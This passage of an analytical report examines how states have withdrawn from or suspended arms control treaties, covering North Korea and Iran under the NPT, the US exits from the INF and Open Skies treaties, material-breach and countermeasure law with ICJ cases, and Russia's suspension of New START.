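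North Korea's defenders can answer that it suspended its earlier withdrawal and never revoked it, and that the United States accepted the word "suspend" in a joint statement. They can add that even if the January 2003 notice had to run for the full three months, that period ended in April. This second argument fails only if the notice was defective in some other way, for example because it did not reach all the parties or because its reasons did not meet the treaty's test.

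Governments have avoided choosing between these positions. At a meeting of NPT parties in 2003, the chair held on to North Korea's nameplate to avoid a debate over whether it belonged on the table. The UN usually counts 191 parties to the treaty, including North Korea. In September 2005, North Korea promised to return to the treaty "at an early date", which suggests that it had left. After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, the Security Council demanded that it "retract its announcement" of withdrawal, which leaves open whether the announcement had any legal effect.

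Leaving North Korea's NPT status unsettled is useful both to states that think it has left and to those that think it is still a member. Declaring that it has left would confirm that a state can break the treaty, withdraw and keep the results. Insisting that it is still a member would mean counting a nuclear-armed state among those that have promised not to have nuclear weapons, and would commit the others to act. No body under the NPT can force them to decide. The answer would have made little difference to North Korea's six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, because the Security Council had separately banned such tests from 2006.

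### Making a leaver answer for earlier violations

North Korea showed that a state can use its NPT membership to get nuclear technology, build up what it needs for a weapon and then leave with three months' notice or less. Since then, governments and experts have looked for ways to make this harder without changing Article X. An amendment is almost impossible because it needs the approval of all five nuclear powers and every state on the IAEA's board, among others.

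Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties provides that withdrawal does not cancel duties and legal situations that arose while the treaty was in force. The Security Council applied this to the NPT in resolution 1887 of September 2009, affirming that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before it left. The resolution also encouraged countries that export nuclear equipment to require in their contracts that a buyer who leaves the treaty return the equipment or keep it under inspection.

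Pierre Goldschmidt, a former deputy head of the IAEA, wanted the Council to go further and decide in advance how to respond to some withdrawals. If a state left after the IAEA had found it in breach of its inspection agreement, the Council would treat the withdrawal as a threat to peace and require the state to admit inspectors anyway. The advantage of deciding early is that permanent members might agree to a general rule when they do not yet know which of their friends it will affect.

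Many governments in the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, have resisted such plans as an attempt to rewrite the sovereign right to withdraw. They add that the nuclear powers have been slow to meet their own duty under the NPT to negotiate disarmament. If the penalties for lawful exit are too heavy, a government that has decided to build a bomb could also remain a member and hide the work, giving the others less warning than a withdrawal notice would. The proposals would have little effect on a country as isolated as North Korea, but they could matter to one that still trades and has powerful friends.

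### Iran's threats to leave

Iran has belonged to the NPT since 1970, and its leaders considered leaving well before the recent wars. *Is Iran Planning to Withdraw From the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, by Ali Alfoneh of the Arab Gulf States Institute, describes a new book by the former diplomat Hossein Mousavian that recounts an April 2019 conversation with Javad Zarif, then the foreign minister. The United States had pulled out of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran the year before. Zarif said he had proposed that Iran suspend its NPT commitments while opening direct talks with Trump, much as North Korea had combined the two in 1993. According to an Iranian news site's headline cited in the article, the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, accepted leaving the treaty but refused the talks.

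In June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, according to Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026). The United States joined the strikes, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA. Iran later let inspectors visit some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power reactor, but not the bombed ones.

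Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. According to Mamaev (2026), in *В Иране заявили, что не выходили из договора о нераспространении ядерного оружия*, Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending the war on 18 June, in which Iran reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT and promised not to build nuclear weapons. The two governments gave themselves 60 days to reach a final agreement, but had not reached one when the period ended on 17 August.

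On 9 September the IAEA's board voted by 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight members abstaining. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act, since Russia and China can veto any action and joined Iran in condemning the vote. A similar report in 2006 led to a series of resolutions and sanctions. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA argued that the attacks had made safe access to the sites "materially impossible". Iran's president offered inspections, but only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

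The most prominent Iranian official to raise withdrawal has been Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council. In August he argued that NPT membership had done nothing to prevent an American attack. Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) reported that he told Al Jazeera in September that Iran had not decided and that the decision would depend on Washington. He added that Iran still followed a religious decree by the late Khamenei against making atomic weapons. By 1 November he had suggested a more specific condition. *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported him suggesting that Iran could leave if the fighting started again.

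Parliament has gone further than the government. Lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill to parliament's presiding board in September, according to *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. By late November they had drafted several bills and were waiting for the leadership to decide, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026). The Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, has also called for a review of NPT membership.

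As of early December 2026, Iran had not given notice of withdrawal. Its foreign ministry confirmed on 23 November that it was still a party and had not decided to leave, according to Sputnik's *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出* (2026). On 1 December, Trump told reporters that the United States no longer wanted an agreement with Iran "in any way, shape, or form", Xinhua's *Trump says U.S. no longer seeking agreement with Iran* (2026) reported.

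If Iran did withdraw, its stated reasons would probably fit Article X better than North Korea's did, because air strikes on nuclear sites are extraordinary and plainly related to the treaty's subject. The other parties could reply that Iran helped cause the crisis by failing to account for its nuclear material, but the clause does not require a withdrawing state to be blameless.

It is harder to tell whether Iran means its threat to leave the NPT. Alfoneh takes the 2019 conversation as a sign that the inclination to leave may be systemic and not just a tactic. The government's behaviour since August looks more like bargaining. It has made the threat conditional on what the United States does, and such a threat gives Iran leverage only while it remains in the treaty. Parliament supports this bargaining by drafting bills and then waiting for instructions. Both explanations could be true, since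 a threat works better if the government would not much mind carrying it out.

UN sanctions returned in 2025, so Iran has already suffered much of the penalty that might have deterred it from leaving the NPT. But leaving would risk the support of Russia and China, which have shielded it at the Security Council. Its neighbours might also respond. Saudi Arabia's crown prince has threatened to develop nuclear weapons if Iran does. The Arms Control Association's *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Makes Solving the Iranian Nuclear Challenge Much Harder* (2026) objects to an American plan to supply Saudi Arabia with nuclear technology without the stricter inspections that Washington wants Iran to accept. Iran has long refused restrictions that apply to it alone.

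### How the parties used the notice periods

The ABM Treaty's six-month notice period did not change the American decision, because Bush and Putin had already tried and failed to agree on amendments, but it did allow an orderly exit. In October 2001 the Pentagon had already postponed several missile-tracking tests that might have broken the treaty, and the United States waited until 15 June 2002, two days after the treaty ended, to begin building interceptor silos in Alaska. The notice period also gave the two governments a reason to finish the Moscow Treaty before the ABM Treaty ended. An orderly exit was possible because the two governments were on good terms and because the United States lost little by waiting, as its interceptors were not ready.

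The notice period did affect the outcome in 1993. It gave the United States a deadline for offering something, and North Korea obtained the direct talks it had wanted for years. Without the three months' notice, North Korea could have left in March, and the negotiations that led to the freeze might never have begun. But the deadline also meant that North Korea gained from giving notice. The United States then accepted a suspension with no end date, which let North Korea resume its withdrawal ten years later with only one day of notice left. A rule requiring a party to either complete its withdrawal or restart the notice period would have prevented this without burdening a party acting in good faith.

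The notice period could be dangerous for Iran. If it gave notice, Israel and the United States would know they had three months before the inspectors' legal rights expired, and either might treat that as a reason to strike. This may help explain why Iranian officials are far more willing to talk about withdrawal than to begin it. The danger also gives Iran a reason to prepare in secret first and give notice late in the process.

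Three months' notice is also less useful when the other parties can't monitor the withdrawing state. In 1993, inspectors in North Korea could confirm that the reactor's fuel was still in place. The IAEA has had no access to Iran's bombed facilities since June 2025, so if Iran gave notice, the other parties would have to guess during those three months how close it already was to a weapon.

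## Leaving a treaty because a rival is accused of cheating

When the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, it did not accuse Russia of anything. It left two more treaties with Russia in 2019 and 2020, citing Russian cheating as its main reason each time. Russia denied both charges, and neither treaty had a court that could settle the dispute.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in December 1987, banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. Missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft stayed legal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019), the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Each side could inspect listed sites at short notice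 and keep a permanent watch outside one of the other's missile factories. The ban had no end date, but the inspections ended in May 2001, ten years after the two countries finished destroying their missiles. From then on, each had to rely on satellites and other intelligence.

### The charge against the 9M729

In July 2014 the United States formally accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and complained that the Americans had given no details. The United States did not publicly identify the missile as the 9M729 until late 2017. Russia then admitted that the missile existed, but not that it could fly 500 kilometres.

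The treaty's testing rules made this kind of violation hard to detect. They allowed each side to test a sea-launched or air-launched missile at any range from a fixed launcher on land. Daniel Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said in November 2018 that Russia had fired the missile from a fixed launcher to a range well over 500 kilometres, and then from a mobile launcher to a range under 500 kilometres. Either test could have been lawful by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile, land-based missile with a banned range.

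The American case therefore depends on showing that both kinds of test used the same missile, which is much harder than spotting a launch. The tests began in 2008, but Rose Gottemoeller, a senior arms control official under President Obama, testified that the United States learned only later in the series that the missile was ground-launched.

Russia said that the 9M729 was an upgraded short-range missile that had flown less than 480 kilometres in a maximum-range test in September 2017. A short test flight proves little, because the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel.

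Obama stayed in the treaty and pressed Russia to comply, and at first the Trump administration did the same. In December 2017 it announced economic measures against those who had developed and built the missile, and began research, within the treaty's limits, on an American equivalent. It promised to stop both if Russia complied. But on 20 October 2018 Trump announced that the United States would leave.

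On 4 December Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to return to compliance. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice under the treaty's supreme interests clause. Russia suspended its own obligations the same day, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

America's allies became more certain of the violation during these months. In October 2018 NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said only that a violation was the "most plausible assessment". On 4 December the allies said they had concluded that Russia had broken the treaty. Coats had published a fuller account of the evidence four days earlier, which may have helped persuade them. But Trump had already announced the withdrawal, so they also had a political reason to show unity.

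### Russia's counter-charges

Russia accused the United States of three violations of its own, and pressed them harder after the American finding of 2014.

| Charge | Reply | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's 9M729 has a banned range | It flies less than 480 km | Very little, since the United States kept its test data secret |
| American launchers in Romania can fire cruise missiles | They lack the necessary software and equipment | The launcher's structure, but not its software |
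| American target missiles are banned missiles | The treaty allows old rocket motors in research, including as targets | The treaty's text and the public record of tests |
| American armed drones are cruise missiles | Drones land and fly again | The treaty's text and how drones work |

The charges about target missiles and drones are mainly arguments about what the treaty means, so any lawyer could assess them. The United States has the stronger argument about target missiles, because they never carried warheads and the treaty covered only missiles that delivered weapons. The charge about drones is less clear. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that flies mostly by aerodynamic lift, and an armed drone arguably fits that definition. But a drone drops its weapon and returns to base, which makes it more like an aircraft than a missile.

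Russia's strongest argument concerned the launchers in Romania. They belong to Aegis Ashore, a missile defence system that became operational there in May 2016, and they use parts of the Mk-41 launcher, which American warships use to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States insisted that the land version could launch only defensive interceptors. The Congressional Research Service judged that the launchers would break the treaty only if they fired a cruise missile from land. It also judged that Russia would be hard to convince, because the treaty did not require the land and ship versions to look different.

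Russia's worry became more understandable in August 2019. About two weeks after the treaty ended, the United States fired a cruise missile from a Mk-41 launcher on land. The test showed that the launcher could be adapted to do this, but not that the ones in Romania had been.

### Evidence that others cannot see

One suspicious sign is weak evidence when most governments are honest. Suppose one government in ten is cheating, and intelligence services see a certain sign in 90 percent of the cheats and, by mistake, in 10 percent of the honest governments. Among 100 governments, they will see it in 9 cheats and 9 honest governments, so an accusation based on it will be right half the time. If they wait for a second, independent sign of the same quality, they will see both signs in about 8 cheats and 1 honest government, so an accusation will be right about 90 percent of the time.

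This is a good reason for the six-year gap between the first test and the formal accusation, although some senators suspected that Obama's officials had kept quiet to protect another arms treaty, New START. But an outsider could not tell how many signs of cheating the United States had, or whether they were independent of each other. The United States gave Russia the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved, but it did not publish these details, probably because they would have shown what its intelligence services could see.

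In January 2019 Russia offered to display its 9M729 missile if the United States showed that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused, arguing that looking at a missile would not show how far it could fly, and demanded that Russia destroy all its 9M729 missiles and their launchers. Russia then showed the missile's canister to journalists and foreign officers, but NATO governments stayed away.

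The Americans were right that a closed canister proves nothing. But a proper examination of the fuel tank and engine would have narrowed the estimates of how far the missile could fly, and the United States would have lost little by opening its own launchers to inspection, since it said they were harmless. The American demand also left Russia no way to clear itself, because Russia would have had to destroy the 9M729 even if the missile had been lawful.

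Even so, the charge was probably true. Obama's officials made it even though they wanted to preserve the treaty, and European governments that also wanted to preserve it came to accept the charge. Russia also refused to acknowledge the missile until the United States named it. The war in Ukraine later provided more direct evidence. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukrainian targets since August, and Ukrainian officials said one missile flew more than 1,200 kilometres. Ukraine is not neutral, but it could examine the wreckage, which nobody outside Russia could do in 2019.

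### Russia's missile or China's

The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* records that in October 2018 Trump cited both Russia's violation and China's intermediate-range missiles as reasons for leaving. China had never joined the treaty. The American commander in the Pacific told Congress in 2017 that about 95 percent of China's missiles would have violated the treaty if China had been a member. The treaty applied worldwide, so the United States could not respond by basing intermediate-range missiles on land in Asia.

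There is good evidence that China mattered a great deal in the US decision to leave the INF Treaty. Leaving did nothing to remove the 9M729, the missile that the US said violated the treaty, and it freed Russia to build more. Two Democratic members of Congress, Adam Smith and Jim Cooper, objected that withdrawal gave Russia a "free pass for violating" the treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (2019). James Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, had said in 2017 that the violation gave Russia no significant military advantage. John Bolton, who became Trump's national security adviser in 2018 and went to Moscow to convey the decision, had co-written an article in 2014 calling the treaty obsolete "even before Russia cheated".

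But the United States had stayed in the treaty for years while China built its missiles, and as late as December 2017 the Trump administration called it a pillar of international security. A two-party treaty is also worth little to one party if the other is cheating, because it then restrains only the party that complies.

Russia's violation probably allowed the United States to leave without losing its allies' support, but much of its reason for wanting to leave was China. NATO would have had no reason to blame Russia for the treaty's end if Russia had been complying. Without China, the United States would have had more reason to accept a compromise over inspections, or to stay in the treaty and keep pressing Russia.

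Russia also had reasons for wanting to escape the treaty's limits that were unrelated to American compliance. Brookings, a Washington research institute, notes that Russia's defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, was reported to have raised the idea of leaving as early as 2005, and called the treaty a Cold War relic the next year. In 2007 Ivanov told his American counterpart that Russia wanted missiles of the kind the treaty banned to counter Iran, Pakistan and China. That October, Putin proposed making the ban worldwide. The United States supported the idea, but no other country with such missiles joined. Both parties therefore had the same problem with states outside the treaty, and the only clause for dealing with it was the withdrawal clause.

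### What each side has deployed since

In 2019 Putin declared a moratorium, promising not to deploy missiles the treaty had banned in any region until American ones arrived there. NATO governments rejected an invitation to do the same because they believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025) cites reports that Russia had four battalions with the missile in 2019 and has possibly added a fifth since.

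In October 2020, Putin tried to address these doubts by offering inspections to confirm that there were no 9M729 missiles in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, in return for inspections of the Aegis Ashore launchers. In January 2022, the United States said it was willing to discuss limits on such missiles and ways to verify them, but it broke off the talks after Russia invaded Ukraine the next month.

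In September 2023 the US Navy took a containerised launcher, designed to be able to fire Tomahawks, to the Danish island of Bornholm for an exercise. The US Army's first deployments were in Asia, as the argument about China would predict. In April 2024 it took Typhon, a land-based launcher that uses a variant of the Mk-41 and can fire Tomahawks, to the Philippines for exercises. In July 2025 it took Typhon and a new hypersonic missile to Australia. The United States had no permanent deployment in Europe, but it planned one. *US to send Tomahawks, hypersonics, other long-range fires to Germany* (Judson, 2024) reported the original announcement of July 2024, under which the missiles were to start arriving in 2026.

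Russia ended its moratorium on 4 August 2025. Its foreign ministry, quoted by the Kyiv Independent, argued that the situation was "developing towards the actual deployment" of American missiles in Europe and the Asia-Pacific. The ministry mentioned the plan for Germany, according to the Millennium Post's *Russia says it no longer will abide by its self-imposed moratorium* (2025). The original promise had applied region by region and had depended on missiles arriving, not on plans to send them. Russia had fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine in November 2024, while the moratorium was supposedly still in force.

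The forecast about Germany now looks doubtful. In May, Höller's *German defense minister laments long-range strike ‘gap’ caused by planned US drawdown* (2026) reported that Germany was unlikely to get Typhon launchers, whether by hosting an American unit or by buying them. In June, ntv's *Streichen USA "Tomahawks" für Deutschland aus Rücksicht auf Moskau?* (2026) cited a report that the Pentagon was planning to drop the deployment, partly because officials feared it would provoke Russia. The United States had also used thousands of Tomahawk and Patriot missiles in the war with Iran, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said the Americans did not have enough for themselves.

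Russia has put the Oreshnik missile in Belarus. *The Bear With The Bomb* (Loss and Westgaard, 2026) reports that it also moved some nuclear warheads there in May 2026. European countries are developing their own long-range missiles, but YAC News' *NATO plans deep strikes on Russian bases and factories if attacked* (2026) reports that most are due only from 2027. The end of the treaty has so far given the United States more freedom in Asia, while its European allies face more Russian missiles than before and have few land-based missiles to respond with.

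### Disputes over the Open Skies flights

The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992 and in force from 2002, let its parties fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over each other's entire territory. Officials from the observed country travelled on board, and all parties could obtain the pictures. Ian Davis, in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*, counts 34 parties before the American exit and more than 1,500 flights. The United States could receive up to 42 flights a year, as could Russia and Belarus together, which counted as one party for this purpose.

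Everyone could see what Russia was doing under this treaty, because Russia told other countries where they could not fly. The parties disagreed about whether Russia's restrictions were lawful and how much they mattered.

In 2014 Russia limited Open Skies Treaty flights over Kaliningrad to a total length of 500 kilometres. It said a Polish aircraft had flown back and forth that year and disrupted the area's only international airport. Other governments replied that the treaty did not allow such a limit and that Kaliningrad was full of military sites. Russia claimed a flight within the limit could still photograph 77 to 98 percent of the territory (Reif and Bugos, 2020, *Critics Question U.S. Open Skies Complaints*).

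The other dispute concerned Georgia. The treaty bars flights within 10 kilometres of the border of a state that is not a party. After its 2008 war with Georgia, Russia recognised two breakaway Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states. From 2010 it used this rule to close a strip along its border with them to flights. Almost no other government recognises the two regions, and accepting the closed strip would have meant accepting Russia's position that they were independent. Georgia banned Russian flights over its own territory in 2012. The dispute prevented the parties from agreeing on quotas for 2018, and there were no regular flights that year.

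The United States responded to the Kaliningrad limit by restricting Russian flights over Hawaii, home of the Pacific Fleet, and over an interceptor base in Alaska. It also withdrew overnight accommodation for Russian crews at two air bases. Russia then reduced the number of airfields that American aircraft could use.

In February 2020 Russia allowed the United States, Estonia and Lithuania to make a 505-kilometre flight over Kaliningrad. An American ambassador called it "very cooperative". Davis suggests that Russia may have timed the concession to influence Washington's debate over leaving the treaty. An American official dismissed the concession as a sign that Russia regarded its legal duties as optional.

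### Two exits from Open Skies

In May 2020 the United States announced its withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty and offered to reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance within the six-month notice period. The withdrawal took effect on 22 November, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said that America was "more secure because of it" (Reif and Bugos, 2020, *U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal*).

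As with the INF Treaty, the administration had reasons for leaving besides the violations. It accused Russia of using the flights to choose targets in the United States and Europe, though one of its own officials conceded that this did not violate the treaty. It also argued that commercial satellites had made the flights obsolete. Critics pointed out that the flights could hardly be both obsolete and a serious threat. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty*, most analysts had already agreed when the United States signed the treaty that the flights would add little to what satellites could see.

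America's allies agreed that Russia was restricting flights improperly, but they stayed in the treaty. Twelve European governments announced this position jointly the day after the American decision. Most parties had few or no satellites of their own, so the flights gave them pictures they could otherwise get only by asking Washington. The allies needed the treaty more than the United States did, so they did not consider the same violation a good enough reason to leave.

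After the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, Russia could no longer fly over American territory, but the remaining members could still photograph Russia and might pass the pictures to the United States. Arms Control Today's *Russia May Leave Open Skies Treaty* describes two conditions Russia set for staying. The other parties had to guarantee in writing that they would not share the data with the United States and that they would let Russia fly over American bases in Europe.

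The worry about data was reasonable, but a written promise would not have removed it, since Russia had no way to tell whether a US ally had shared a photograph. Russia also left little time to negotiate. On 22 December 2020 it demanded legally binding acceptance by 1 January. Sixteen European governments refused but offered to keep talking. According to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*, Putin had already said publicly that Russia could not let NATO members make everything available to the Americans. In January Russia began the domestic steps for withdrawal.

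Russian officials said they might reconsider if the United States returned. President Biden had criticised Trump's decision to leave, but rejoining would have required a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The State Department also told allies that returning to a treaty Russia was violating would send the "wrong message". In May 2021 the United States told Russia it would not rejoin. Russia gave notice in June and left on 18 December.

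The treaty still has 32 parties, but it has lost much of its purpose. Almost a third of all flights had been over Russia and Belarus, and NATO members do not fly over each other. In its *Foreign Ministry statement on the withdrawal of the Russian Federation* (2021), Russia estimated that the two exits had reduced the area covered by about 80 percent, and it blamed the United States for starting the process.

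### Limiting flights compared with leaving

The American limits on flights over Hawaii and Alaska restricted Russia in roughly the same way that Russia had restricted others. The United States could have lifted them at any time, and they took nothing away from its allies. Russia responded with a further restriction, but the flights continued, apart from the year lost to the dispute with Georgia. It is impossible to say whether the limits led Russia to allow the longer Kaliningrad flight of 2020, because by then the United States was also threatening to withdraw.

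Leaving the Open Skies Treaty hurt the United States and its allies as well as Russia. American aircraft had flown over Russia about three times as often as Russian aircraft had flown over the United States, so the United States lost more flights than Russia did. It also lost its seat and vote on the commission where the parties discussed violations. Biden found the decision hard to reverse because the Senate would have had to approve the treaty again and the Air Force was already retiring the aircraft used for the flights.

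A proportionate response was harder to find under the INF Treaty. To build even a few banned missiles, the United States would have had to suspend its obligations first or break the treaty itself. Its lawful options included sanctions, research, and more missiles on ships and aircraft. But Trump announced the exit only ten months after his administration adopted its plan of sanctions and research, which gave Russia little time to feel the effect of either.

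Leaving the INF Treaty also gave up less than leaving Open Skies did. INF inspections had ended in 2001, so once Russia deployed the 9M729, the treaty did little more than restrain the United States, although it probably still discouraged Russia from deploying such missiles openly and in large numbers. Russia's violations of Open Skies affected only flights over Kaliningrad, a strip along the Georgian border and an occasional military exercise, and the rest of the country remained open to observation.

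## Suspending duties after another party's breach

When the United States suspended the INF Treaty in 2019, it relied on the rule about material breach in Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention*. The United States never ratified the convention, but the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has held that Article 60 largely reflects customary law, which also binds states that haven't joined.

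### What Article 60 allows

Unlawfully repudiating a treaty is a material breach. Whether any other breach is material depends on the importance of the provision violated, not the size of the violation. Under a literal reading, one missile over the limit could be a material breach, while years of ignoring a minor reporting rule might not be. A material breach doesn't release anyone automatically, because the injured party has to invoke it and may prefer not to.

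| Who may act | When | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| The other party to a two-party treaty | After any material breach | End the treaty, or suspend all or part of it |
| All the other parties to a larger treaty, if unanimous | After any material breach | End or suspend it, either towards the violator or among everyone |
| A party that the breach specially affects | After a material breach that harms it in particular | Suspend the treaty between itself and the violator |
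| Any party except the violator | If the breach radically changes every party's position | Suspend its own duties towards everyone |

The lawyers who drafted the last of these rules had disarmament in mind. Suppose five neighbours agree to keep no more than 100 tanks each, and one builds 300. Suspending the treaty only towards the violator would not help the others, because any extra tank a country built would still break its promise to the three that had complied. The rule lets each complying country rearm without waiting for the rest to agree. But one violation can then undo the whole treaty, because a country that rearms against the violator also becomes more dangerous to everyone else.

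Article 60 does not allow a state to suspend provisions of humanitarian treaties that protect people, especially bans on reprisals. If an enemy tortures its prisoners of war, a government still may not torture the prisoners it holds.

Under Article 45, a state also loses its right to invoke a breach if, after learning of it, the state agrees that the treaty remains in force or behaves as if it accepts this. A government that waits to invoke a breach until it wants a way out of the treaty may therefore have lost the right to do so.

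### Notice and objections

Under Articles 65 to 68 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that wants to suspend or end a treaty must notify the other parties in writing of what it intends to do and why. It must then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If no party objects, it can go ahead. It can also revoke its notice before the notice takes effect. This last rule was at issue in North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

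If another party objects to the suspension, the two sides must look for a peaceful settlement. After 12 months without one, either side can ask the UN Secretary-General to start conciliation, but the conciliators' conclusions are not binding. A government accused of a serious violation will usually object, so the procedure can easily end without resolving the dispute.

The notice requirement also has a gap, because a state that suspended its duties without notice can still give notice when another party accuses it of a violation. The state needs a valid ground for the suspension, but it may first present that ground after it has stopped complying.

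### Countermeasures

A state can also respond to a violation with a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act meant to make the other state comply again. The treaty stays fully in force, but the law temporarily excuses the injured state from a particular duty. The original violation need not be material, and the injured state can set aside a duty from a different treaty.

A state may suspend its duties only in response to an actual violation, and only toward the state responsible. It must first ask that state to stop or make amends. The effects of the suspension must be proportionate to the injury, and the suspension should be reversible, because its purpose is to restore compliance.

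If a rival stops sending data about its missiles, withholding similar data easily meets these conditions, since the injured state can start sending it again at any time. Building 200 extra missiles would be much harder to justify because, although the state could later dismantle them, the response would be out of proportion to the missing data.

### The dams on the Danube

The ICJ applied these rules in 1997 to a dispute over two dams. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube, at Gabčíkovo in Slovakia and Nagymaros in Hungary. Hungary suspended work at Nagymaros in May 1989, three months after agreeing to speed the project up, and later abandoned the dam. It feared damage to wildlife and to the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water.

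By then, Czechoslovakia had almost finished its part of the project. The ICJ noted that Czechoslovakia could have invoked Hungary's breach to end the treaty, but that this would not have brought the project closer to completion. Czechoslovakia instead began building a substitute dam on its own territory in November 1991. On 19 May 1992, Hungary announced that it would terminate the treaty six days later. That October, Czechoslovakia dammed the river and diverted 80 to 90 percent of its water into a canal serving the Gabčíkovo power plant.

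The court found that both countries had broken the law. Hungary had not shown that the environmental danger was imminent in 1989, and had other ways to deal with it. Czechoslovakia was responding to a real violation and had repeatedly asked Hungary to resume work, but its substitute dam was not a lawful countermeasure because taking control of most of a shared river was disproportionate.

Hungary's termination was also invalid. Czechoslovakia had the right to build the new dam and violated the treaty only when it diverted the water, five months after Hungary's notice. Hungary could not end the treaty over a breach that had not yet happened. Even if Hungary had waited, it could not have relied on the diversion, because its own earlier violation had led to it.

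Hungary argued that its 1977 treaty could not survive because both sides had repudiated it. The ICJ held that the treaty was still in force, because otherwise two governments that had each broken a treaty could escape it without agreeing to end it.

The distinction between preparing and acting works reasonably well for a dam, because anyone can see when the water stops. It is harder to apply to weapons, where a government that waits for a rival to deploy a banned missile may be years behind by then. Under the ruling, that government can still prepare its own response, as long as the preparations do not violate the treaty.

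### Greece and Macedonia

A 2011 case made it harder to use an old or minor violation as an excuse for suspending treaty duties. Greece objected to its neighbour calling itself Macedonia, which is also the name of a Greek region. In the 1995 Interim Accord, Greece promised not to oppose its neighbour's membership in international organisations, unless the organisation was to call it something other than "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia". According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 5 December 2011* (2011), Greece nevertheless objected when NATO considered inviting the country to join in April 2008, because the two had not settled the name dispute.

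When Macedonia sued, Greece denied breaking the agreement but argued that any breach would be justified because Macedonia had broken it first. Its complaints included school textbooks, the renaming of an airport and billboards showing an altered Greek flag. Greece offered three legal grounds: Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, countermeasures, and a principle that a party may withhold performance while the other side fails to perform. It claimed that this last principle required neither notice nor proof beforehand.

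In the ICJ's *Application of Interim Accord* (2011), the judges found that Macedonia had committed only one violation, when an army regiment used a banned symbol in 2004. The regiment stopped that year after Greece complained. This was not a material breach, and Greece had not shown that its objection four years later was a response to it. The objection could not be a countermeasure either, because the violation had already ended. The court ruled against Greece by 15 votes to 1. Judge Simma (2011) agreed that the court was right to reject all three of Greece's defences.

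The ICJ did not decide whether the third principle exists in international law. If it does, a party could stop performing without notice, which would make the procedure in Article 65 almost pointless.

The ICJ declared that Greece had broken the agreement but ordered nothing more. Greece still largely got what it wanted, because Macedonia joined NATO only in 2020, after changing its name to North Macedonia. Even so, a government that invokes another party's breach before the ICJ now has to prove the breach and show that its own actions were a response to it. Arms control treaties rarely give a court the power to review such claims.

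### Russia's suspension of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. The two countries stopped the inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. In January 2023 the US State Department reported that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections and declining to meet in the commission that handled disputes.

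President Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending the treaty. He accused the West of seeking Russia's strategic defeat and of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases. The foreign ministry added that circumstances had fundamentally changed since the signing, and that the United States had violated the limits by wrongly excluding about 100 launchers and bombers from its count. A Russian law put the suspension into effect a week later.

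The United States called Russia's suspension of New START legally invalid, and it had the better argument. The treaty had a withdrawal clause but no clause allowing one side to suspend it, so Russia needed a ground from general treaty law. Military aid to Ukraine did not breach New START, and the ICJ had held in 1997 that only a breach of the treaty itself can justify ending it. Changed circumstances were also a weak ground, because the Vienna Convention bars a state from relying on a change that results from its own breach of a duty to another party. Much of the hostility came from Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which violated the UN Charter.

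The complaint about launchers did concern the treaty. The United States had converted some missile tubes and bombers so that they could no longer carry nuclear weapons, and Russia argued that it could not confirm that the changes were permanent. But Russia had complained about this since 2018 and still agreed in 2021 to extend the treaty for five years. Under Article 45, that agreement counts heavily against Russia's case. Russia also gave a week's notice instead of three months, and its suspension kept inspectors from examining the disputed equipment.

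### The American response

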